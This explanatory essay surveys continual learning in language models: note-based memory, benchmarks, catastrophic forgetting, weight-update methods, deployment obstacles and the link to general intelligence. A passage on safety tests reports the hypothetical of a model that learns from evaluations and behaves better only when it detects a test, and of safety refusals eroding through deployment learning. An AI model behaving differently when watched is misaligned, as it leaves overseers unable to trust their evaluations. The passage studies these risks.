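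Systems that store notes often have trouble finding the right one at the right moment. According to Pathways AI, a newsletter, Claude's memory feature often brings up something irrelevant, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Missing a relevant note can be more serious. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a birthday cake recipe in June, a search for notes about cake may not find the one about the allergy. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark in which a system has to bring up a fact that is only implicitly relevant. The system also has to revise outdated beliefs and combine new facts with old ones, which tests of simple recall don't measure.

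A note may not help an agent even when the agent can see it. Asawa describes an agent that was analysing a series of medical studies and had relevant definitions available, but wrongly dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema that doesn't apply here".

### Ten attempts at a board game

Epoch's benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, to test whether notes help a model get better with practice. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game that Epoch uses. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model normally plays ten times, taking notes as it goes, and its final score is the better of its last two.

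Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well on their last attempts as on their first, even across 30 attempts. Their scores stayed far below an expert's score of 20. The models also experimented little. Players choose a deck of cards before each attempt, and the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst, but some models used the same type of deck every time.

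That finding lasted about three months. Epoch now also has each model play only twice, with instructions to score as high as possible right away, and subtracts that result from its score after ten attempts. Both figures are the better of two scores, so the longer run doesn't get more chances at a lucky score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. The Opus 5.5 result came from one of several experimental settings, so it may overstate the typical gain. But earlier models did no better with ten attempts than with two, and Epoch attributes the change to better notes.

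An independent audit of the July version found that models left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategies. The auditors suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave models a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The game's main danger is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 without the guide. It is much harder to write down how to judge which threat matters, with these cards, on this turn, than to write a general rule like "deal with threats before pursuing objectives". A later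 guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so notes work better when someone can reduce a skill to definite steps.

Many skills are hard to pass on through written notes. An assistant whose headlines an editor has corrected for a year could leave a successor notes such as "keep it dry" and "no puns unless they're very good". The successor would still get many headlines wrong, because the assistant learned what counts as a very good pun from hundreds of corrections. Pathways AI argues that even systematic interviews with experts usually fail to capture most of this tacit knowledge in words. A collection of corrected headlines would convey more than the rules, as the example sentences did for Kalamang, but it would take up more of the context window.

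### Separating learning from ability

A high score on a series of problems doesn't show that a system learned from them, since a strong model may have been good at them from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate learning from initial ability. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. Earlier problems reveal the structure, and a system that remembers it can do better on later ones. The tasks involve software, radio signals, disease studies, a database, poker and sales forecasts.

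In the database task, an agent has to answer 40 questions about product reviews, using at most 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries, and its reward is the share of the 15 queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

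The researchers run every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before each problem. The difference is the gain from experience. To compare tasks with different kinds of reward, they divide it by the most the system could still have gained:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries without memory, for a reward of 0.2, and 6 with memory, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, memory has added 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, a normalised gain of 50%.

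The table shows average gains for three models with different kinds of memory. The simplest kind keeps the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps rewriting its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
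| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms systems designed to manage memory, but their results support a weaker claim. Keeping the history gave the highest gain of any system, and with the same model, ACE gained less than half as much at more than three times the cost. But Mem0 matched the plain history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, though within the margin of error. Each sequence also has only tens of problems, which favors keeping everything, and that advantage would disappear once the history outgrew the context window.

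The gain has to be read alongside the reward. Sonnet with a notepad started lower and gained 18.2%, more than the 16.4% Gemini 3 Flash gained from the whole history, but Flash still earned the higher reward.

A gain of 100% isn't always possible, so the best result, 25.4%, is less poor than it seems. In the radio task, an agent has to report which channels are in use, and reaching 100% requires a perfect report on all 90 scans. Some channels hardly transmit until the last 30 scans, so no learner could know about them earlier. The leaderboard also has no human entry, so it doesn't show how much a capable person would gain. In the disease studies, no system learned much, although experts had judged the hidden structure learnable.

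A learner has to give up false beliefs without discarding what is still true, and the agents' errors show both kinds of failure. One agent forecasting sales took its first feedback to mean that its estimate was too high, and lowered it. It took the next feedback to mean that the new estimate was too low, and went back to the first, although the two results together pointed to a number in between. Other agents kept to an early mistake despite repeated feedback that their answers were wrong.

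To see which systems managed this, the researchers separated the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, when only older experience could help, from the gain on the problems that followed. GPT-5.4, given the whole history, gained almost nothing on those first problems. It adapted to new conditions once it had feedback, but carried little over from the old ones.

The choice of task sequence can determine whether a test detects learning at all. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of sequence, using tasks in coding, online research and reasoning about language. In a compositional sequence, researchers design later tasks so that parts of earlier solutions, pieces of evidence or ways of working are useful again. A naive sequence doesn't ensure that the tasks have anything in common. Differences in how well memory systems learned showed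 clearly on compositional sequences but hardly at all on naive ones. When the tasks had less in common, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse, presumably because the agent applied old experience where it didn't fit. If a study finds that memory doesn't help, the reason may therefore be that its earlier tasks taught nothing useful for the later ones.

### How many examples people and models need

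Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs few examples. Language models compare very differently with people depending on which route they learn by.

Large models learn extremely inefficiently in training. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on a childlike amount of language, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), over 100,000 times as much. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that models are a millionth as efficient as people in training, but doesn't explain the figure. These ratios are rough because children also learn from seeing, touching and being corrected, and start with brains shaped by evolution. Models also learn many languages and far more facts than any child.

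Within a session, the gap between models and people can disappear. Gemini learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who used the same materials. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player when its harness preserved its reasoning. In both cases, the model could apply abilities from its extensive training to a small amount of new material, much as an adult who speaks four languages learns a fifth faster than a child learns a first.

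Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problem many times, can often make up for inefficient training. As Dwarkesh Podcast points out, this requires a task that can be reset and rerun. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times with one decision changed, and the result may take months. A model working on such a task has to learn from the few events it sees, and while its weights stay fixed, it can keep what it learns only in its context window and its notes.

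## Learning that lasts: changing the weights after deployment

A developer could also let a model keep training while people use it, so that its experience changes its weights. The model could then use what it learned without having to find the right note or fit it into its context window. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

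### Why new training erases old abilities

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on one task can spoil its performance on another. Suppose a network with two weights predicts delivery charges. It predicts the first weight for a standard parcel and the sum of both weights for an express parcel. The correct charges are £4 for standard and £10 for express.

The developer first trains the network on standard parcels. The first weight becomes 4 and the second stays at 0, because standard parcels don't use it. The developer then trains the network on express parcels alone. Its first prediction is £4, which is £6 too low. Both weights contribute equally to this error, so training raises each by 3, to 7 and 3. The network now correctly predicts £10 for an express parcel, but £7 for a standard one.

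Weights of 4 and 6 would have given the right charge for both, but nothing in the second round of training favoured them over 7 and 3. Large networks forget for the same reason. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the weights that matter for task A change to suit task B. They also suggest that this forgetting may be avoidable. A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many settings of its weights, so some setting that suits task B probably lies close to the one that suited task A.

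A developer could prevent all forgetting by never changing the weights, but then the model would learn nothing new. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, where plasticity means the capacity to learn new things. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces it to Grossberg's work in the 1980s. A method that reduces forgetting is therefore impressive only if the network still learns the new material.

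People forget too, but gradually. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives a common explanation. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in mostly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. A standard language model has no counterpart to the hippocampus.

### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. If the developer had alternated standard and express parcels, every mistake on a standard parcel would have pushed the first weight back towards 4. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that networks don't forget when the data for all the tasks is available together, because training can then adjust the weights to suit every task.

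The drawback of replaying old examples is that both the storage and the training required grow with the number of tasks. A network that repeated every earlier task each time it learned a new one would need 55 rounds of training for ten tasks, rather than 10, and 5,050 for a hundred tasks, rather than 100. Developers can replay a small sample instead, but then they have to decide which old abilities the sample must protect.

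That decision is difficult with language models. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, call replay popular and effective, but point out that these models go through several rounds of training. A developer adding new facts has to preserve general knowledge from the first round and the ability to follow instructions from a later one.

### Protecting the important weights

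Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted a network to keep old abilities without storing the old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to task A and then makes the important ones harder to change. While the network learns task B, training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ\*_A,ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the network's error on task B.
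- θᵢ is the current value of weight number *i*, and θ\*_A,ᵢ is the value it had after training on task A.
- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to task A. It is high if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's answers on task A.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

The total is the error on the new task plus a penalty for every weight that has moved. Each weight's penalty is the square of the distance it has moved since task A, multiplied by the weight's importance and by half of λ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

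In the delivery example, the first weight has a stiff spring and the second has none, because standard parcels don't use it. Training on express parcels therefore leaves the first weight at 4 and raises the second to 6, so the network predicts both charges correctly. If the springs were equally stiff, then with one choice of stiffness the weights would end at 5.5 and 1.5, and the network would predict £5.50 for a standard parcel instead of £4, and £7 for an express one instead of £10.

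The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then made further tasks by scrambling the pixels of the images. Each task used a new rearrangement, applied identically to every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on changing each weight, it forgot less but couldn't learn the next task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a series of tasks, and its error rate rose only modestly.

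They also trained a network on ten Atari video games, returning to each game several times. A total score of 10 meant it played all ten at human level or better. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, but with elastic weight consolidation the network learned several games. Replaying recent experience from each game and reserving a few weights for each one also helped.

A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. This trade-off is consistent with the dilemma, since a protected weight is less free to change. Recognizing scrambled digits is also much simpler than the work of a general assistant. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, one of Kirkpatrick's co-authors, still named continuous learning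 as an unsolved problem.

### Small added modules

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of new ones. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights in one part of a network form a large table of numbers, and LoRA adds the product of two much narrower tables to it. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. Two narrow tables with a width of 16 have about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. A developer who dislikes the result can remove the new weights and get the original model back.

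Transformer reports that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The article compares a LoRA module to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Research that Lin and colleagues cite supports the comparison, since models trained with LoRA forget less than models with all their weights trained, but also learn less.

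Freezing the original weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, because the module affects the model's answers on every subject while it is attached. If a developer trains one module on a series of facts, later facts can also overwrite earlier ones. Giving each task its own module avoids this, but the system has to choose the right module for each request.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for a way to store a fact without disturbing weights that the model needs for everything else. They replaced one part of a small language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding numbers that training can change. The model consults only a tiny share of the slots for each piece of text. Their method then works like this:

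1. The researchers record which slots the model consults on 1,000 batches of ordinary training text.
2. When a new fact arrives, they count how often the model consults each slot while processing it.
3. They give each slot a score, which is high if the new fact uses the slot a lot and ordinary text rarely does.
4. They train the 500 slots with the highest scores and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

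The slot's score is its share of all consultations for the new fact, multiplied by log[1,001 / (*n* + 1)], where *n* is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 batches used it, the logarithm is log(1), or 0, so the slot gets the lowest possible score however often the model uses it for the new fact. If only nine batches used it, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method therefore tends not to change slots that help with common tasks such as grammar.

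The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and measured how its score fell on a separate set of factual questions:

| What training could change | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA module | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with selected slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others, so it didn't avoid forgetting merely by failing to learn. When the researchers instead trained every slot the model had consulted, catastrophic forgetting returned.

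The model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the tests were about facts, not skills such as handling a difficult customer. It also had memory slots from the start of training, unlike most existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) partly removes that last limitation by adding memory layers to models after their main training. Training selected slots caused little forgetting here too, whereas training all the weights made the models much worse at school mathematics.

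### Models that write their own training data

Students often rewrite a lecture in their own words before an exam. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, applied a similar idea to a model with seven billion weights. Their system, SEAL, trains the model to write useful training material for itself:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
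2. The researchers train a temporary copy of the model on this list, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of lists that led to the best answers.

The table shows the share of questions that models answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
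|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. The model learned much more when the same information appeared in several forms, and reinforcement learning made the training material it wrote for itself about as useful as material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But it still got more than half the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues had chosen the passages because the model could fully understand them when they were in its context window.

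SEAL also causes forgetting. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though they didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures the effect of each update before accepting it, and blocks or shrinks those that would cause too much forgetting. Blocking an update protects old knowledge, but the model then learns less of the new material.

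Two more problems limit SEAL's use outside the laboratory. Testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and question a copy of the model. The reinforcement learning requires a set of questions and answers for every passage, which ordinary experience doesn't supply.

### Twenty facts in a row

A model can recite a fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities by teaching small Qwen3 models a series of invented facts. One was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. A model that can use this fact should know that a zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

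The researchers taught each fact either by repeating the same statement in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After 20 facts, models taught with repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for models taught with varied examples.

It would be natural to suppose that varied examples store a fact more firmly. A further experiment contradicts this. The researchers taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the teaching method separately for the original fact and the later ones. These are the scores on the original fact at the end:

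| How they taught the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model kept a fact depended on how it learned later ones. The way it learned the original fact made no clear difference. Training a model repeatedly on a single sentence may disturb how it answers questions in general, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also tried to keep successive updates from overlapping inside the network, but this hardly improved retention.

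The models partly retained some of the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Yet in the typical case, it kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact. The reversal curse was also partly a problem of retrieving what a model had stored. If forgetting is often a failure of retrieval, a remedy might restore access to a fact without teaching it again.

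The models were small and the test covered only 20 facts, far fewer than a new employee learns in a week. Putting a fact in the prompt was also much easier than changing the weights, and it let the original model answer 91% of questions acceptably under a more lenient marking scheme. For isolated facts, adding them to the context window still works better than changing the weights.

### Redesigning the network

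Elastic weight consolidation and SEAL change how a fairly ordinary network trains. Google Research has instead tried to build networks whose parts learn at different speeds, roughly as the hippocampus and neocortex do. Transformer describes an early design, Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

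In 2025 Behrouz and colleagues at Google extended this idea in a framework called Nested Learning. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains that fast-changing parts of the network handle the immediate context, slower ones store more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google's test model, Hope, predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard network, and it did well at finding details in long texts. These results show that the design works as a language model, but not that it can learn for months without forgetting. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that forgetting remained an unsolved problem.

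Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is far more optimistic. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, published that algorithm in 2024. It keeps resetting a small share of the network's least useful units to random values so they can learn something else.

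Continual backpropagation mainly addresses the opposite side of the dilemma. Networks that train on a long series of tasks can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones, and fresh units restore it. A network can keep this ability and still forget what it learned before, so evidence that the algorithm preserves plasticity doesn't establish Sutton's stronger claim. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the approach.

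### Obstacles to deployment

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Its nearest example is Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, which the coding-assistant company Cursor updates several times a day. Tab's narrow job makes frequent updates easier to check than they would be for a general assistant.

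The developer of a general assistant would first have to decide whose experience changes which weights. If all users share one set, the model can learn from everyone, but what it learns in one office may be wrong in another. If each user has a separate set, as Wilf-Townsend points out, there will be at least as many models as users. Even at one byte per weight, a full copy of a model with a trillion weights would take up about a terabyte per user.

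Small modules reduce the storage problem, but training one for each user still takes a lot of compute. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network once for all users. This network processes a user's messages, keeps a compact summary of their preferences, and generates the weights of a LoRA module from it. It updates the summary from new messages without rereading the old ones, so the compute per update doesn't grow with the length of the history. This is a promising way to learn someone's preferences, though learning their profession is harder.

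Feedback from users is also hard to interpret. Someone who replies "shorter, please" to a draft email may want this email shorter, or all emails, or every answer the model gives. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that one reply in a recorded conversation may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may give no reliable reason for a lasting change. A misunderstanding that would otherwise end with the conversation affects later users or tasks if it is trained into the weights.

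Some feedback will be malicious. Transformer warns that people could easily push a model towards racism if every reply changed its weights. Separate weights for each user would limit the damage to the attacker's own copy, but each copy would then miss what it could have learned from other users. Shared weights also create a privacy risk, because a confidential figure from one customer could appear in an answer to another.

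Such mistakes are much easier to correct in notes than in weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) observes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A company would face the same difficulty if a customer asked it to delete personal information that a model had learned.

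### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

The Oxford article mainly warns that safety tests cover only the model as it was when tested. Today that is normally the model people use, because its weights stay fixed until the next release. In the article's hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, though nobody has attacked it.

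Catastrophic forgetting makes this worse. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and depends on the same weights as its other behaviour, so new learning could erase it just as it erases trivia. Nobody has observed this sequence in a leading assistant, since none learns this way, but each step follows from how such training works.

Testing more often would help, but the Oxford article points out that a model that learns from every interaction might learn from the tests and behave better only when it detects one. Its other suggestions, none of them fully developed, include keeping a record of what the model has learned, limiting how far it may drift before someone tests it again, and keeping safety behaviour in a part of the network that ordinary use can't change.

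After its release, a model acquires test results, security reviews and sometimes official approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) claims that losing these, rather than the computing power needed, is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, and proposes a method that leaves the released file unchanged. But safety tests measure behaviour, and learning is meant to change behaviour, so an unchanged file wouldn't by itself show that the old results still apply.

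Legal responsibility would also be less clear. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the person least able to notice it.

### Whether long contexts could replace weight updates

These obstacles would matter much less if a model could learn everything it needed within its context window. Dwarkesh Patel describes this position in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, then argues against it. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could fit six months of work experience into its context window and learn well from it, its weights wouldn't have to change.

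A rough calculation suggests that this isn't absurd. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, someone listening or reading throughout would take in nine million words, or about 12 million tokens. Transformer reports that several companies offer context windows of one to two million tokens, so the text alone would require six to twelve times as much. Images and video would add much more. Even if it all fit, many models become less accurate as the context window fills.

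Patel thinks context windows can't be the whole answer. He argues that a store of text that grows with every user and every year would become unmanageable. He adds that people learn by compressing their experience, not by keeping such a record, and that compression helps them see general patterns. He compares today's models, which learn nothing from their work for users, to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He also considers this wasteful, because he estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users.

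Hendrycks and colleagues also reject long contexts as a substitute for long-term memory. They say developers use large context windows to hide models' inability to store new memories, a practice they call a "capability contortion". They argue that relying on long contexts is inefficient, strains the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a module that continually adjusts the weights, such as LoRA, might provide real long-term memory.

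Their claim combines a prediction with a definition. Tests can settle whether long contexts fail after a few weeks, and the answer may change as context windows grow. But if a model worked well for six months from its context window alone, calling this a way of hiding a deficit would only be an objection to how the model had learned.

The evidence so far favours long contexts for facts but not for skills. O'Neill and colleagues' models used a fact far better when it was in the prompt than when it was in their weights. In Epoch AI's board game, however, an experienced player's written advice helped the models only slightly. That doesn't prove that weight updates would do better. Nobody has shown a leading model learning such a skill through its weights from a similarly small amount of play, and the methods that Lin, Zweiger and O'Neill tested mostly stored facts.

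Some researchers think models lack more than memory. Sutton says that all learning is continual and that the field is odd for needing a special term for it. He and Javed argue that an agent must keep revising its picture of the world, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation. On this view, a larger store of text doesn't solve the problem, because no fixed set of weights can prepare a model for everything it will meet.

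Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a related argument in March 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they see the main gap as a lack of autonomy. Engineers choose the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it fails, whereas a toddler decides what to watch and what to try. They propose three connected parts:

- System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text.
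- System B learns by acting and seeing what happens.
- System M monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, and decides what to attend to and which kind of learning to use.

The researchers would shape System M by simulating millions of lifetimes and favouring agents that learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings, much as evolution shaped how animals learn. This is still only a plan, and it would need enormous computing power and realistic simulations. If the researchers are right, preventing forgetting would solve only part of the problem, because a model that forgot nothing would still depend on people to decide what it should learn.

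Others doubt that the problem deserves so much attention. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models could transform the world without continual learning. Mowshowitz's claim is easier to defend than Lambert's, because a technology can have a huge effect without an ability that people have.

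### Forecasts of a solution

In August 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". A longer quotation from that month, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), shows that he wasn't just predicting that long contexts would be enough. He mentions training models specifically to learn from their context and updating a model's weights while it works through that context.

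Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, expects a solution to require a breakthrough about as significant as the first reasoning models, but not a new paradigm. He puts the chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95% on their scale at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten percentage points, and a model must earn more than half of those to exceed 95%, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance of substantial progress on lasting memory by the end of 2028.

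Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a much bolder prediction that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By November 2026 no leading developer had announced a general-purpose model that keeps learning from everyday use by updating its weights. The research published that year was still about small models, single facts and users' preferences. Even with O'Neill and colleagues' best method, a model that had learned 20 facts correctly answered fewer than half the questions about earlier ones.

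Douglas's word "satisfying" could cover a solution that uses notes. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make a practical form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without any new theory. Epoch AI's board-game results from October 2026 fit this more modest forecast, although the gains from better notes were small and the models' weights never changed.

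## Whether meeting every item would amount to general intelligence

Sébastien Bubeck said in 2023 that GPT-4 with memory and learning added would probably count as AGI. If he is right, a developer who solved continual learning today would have built AGI. His view assumes that general intelligence consists of the abilities on Gottfredson's list.

That step combines the claim that general intelligence requires every ability on the list with the claim that having them all is enough. The models of 2026 may already qualify if lasting learning isn't required, and a model that gained it could still fall short if the full list isn't enough.

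### Henry Molaison

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Molaison had fewer seizures afterwards, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, a condition called anterograde amnesia. He reread magazines as if they were new, and he never came to recognise the psychologist Brenda Milner, who worked with him for decades.

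His other abilities survived. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 in 1955. He did crosswords, held conversations and could keep a number in mind for several minutes if nothing distracted him. His situation was roughly that of a language model without stored notes.

His case supports a short argument:

1. Molaison was generally intelligent after his operation.
2. He could learn almost no new facts that lasted.
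3. So a generally intelligent being doesn't need the ability to learn new facts that last.

Someone who thinks lasting learning is necessary could reply that Molaison had already learned for 27 years. But a language model also learned from an enormous amount of text before its release. The reply shows at most that a system needs lasting learning to become generally intelligent, not to remain so.

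Evidence from children supports this weaker requirement. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. Their amnesia for events was so severe that they couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and knew a fairly normal range of facts.

Another reply is that Molaison could still learn some skills. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. Some of his learning therefore lasted, whereas a model with fixed weights and no stored notes keeps nothing. But most people would probably still have called him intelligent even if he had been unable to learn mirror drawing.

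Molaison lost his independence. He lived with family and later in a nursing home, and he couldn't have held a job that required him to remember last week. So the answer depends on what the term "general intelligence" is for. It fits Molaison, despite his lack of lasting learning, if it describes how someone thinks, but not if it describes someone who could take over another adult's work. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system without memory storage amnesic, and they are right that this would severely limit it, but Molaison's case shows that a severe limit doesn't necessarily mean a lack of general intelligence.

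### Abilities that people can do without

Other abilities besides lasting learning also look less necessary when one considers particular people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later graduated from college. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, she would have lost the 20 points for vision and hearing. The psychologist Alison Gopnik adds in Scientific American that abilities can conflict. Young children's minds change so fast that they learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly over long periods. A strict requirement for adult planning would exclude them.

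Some proposed requirements for general intelligence would exclude almost everyone. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Nearly all physicists in 1910 would have failed. The experiment tests for rare genius, which may be a sensible goal for a company that wants scientific discoveries, but ordinary adults are generally intelligent without it.

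These cases don't show that every item is optional. A person who couldn't draw any inference or understand any sentence would be hard to describe as generally intelligent, however good their memory. More plausibly, general intelligence requires a minimum of reasoning and comprehension, plus enough of the other abilities. On that view, a gap in any one of the other abilities doesn't rule out general intelligence, but nobody has a principled way to say how many gaps would.

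### Passing every test and failing the errands

The claim of joint sufficiency faces a different problem, which also has a human example. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with injuries to the frontal lobes of the brain. All three did well on IQ tests but had great trouble organising their daily lives. The researchers sent them to a shopping street to buy a few items, find out some simple facts and be in a certain place at a certain time, while following rules such as not entering a shop except to buy something. Each errand was easy, but the patients left errands undone, broke the rules and wasted effort far more than other people did.

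Anyone who saw only their test scores would have predicted that they would manage the errands. The errands revealed a gap that the separate tests had missed, so only whole tasks can show that a list of abilities has nothing missing. This remains true when a list includes the ability that was missing here, as DeepMind's framework does under "executive functions" (those that direct behaviour towards a goal). Burnell and colleagues accept this, and say that tests of separate faculties can help to explain why a system fails but can't replace tests of the work people want it to do.

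### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the broadest test of whole projects. It contains 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on the freelance website Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

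A model receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet both criteria. The evaluators agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

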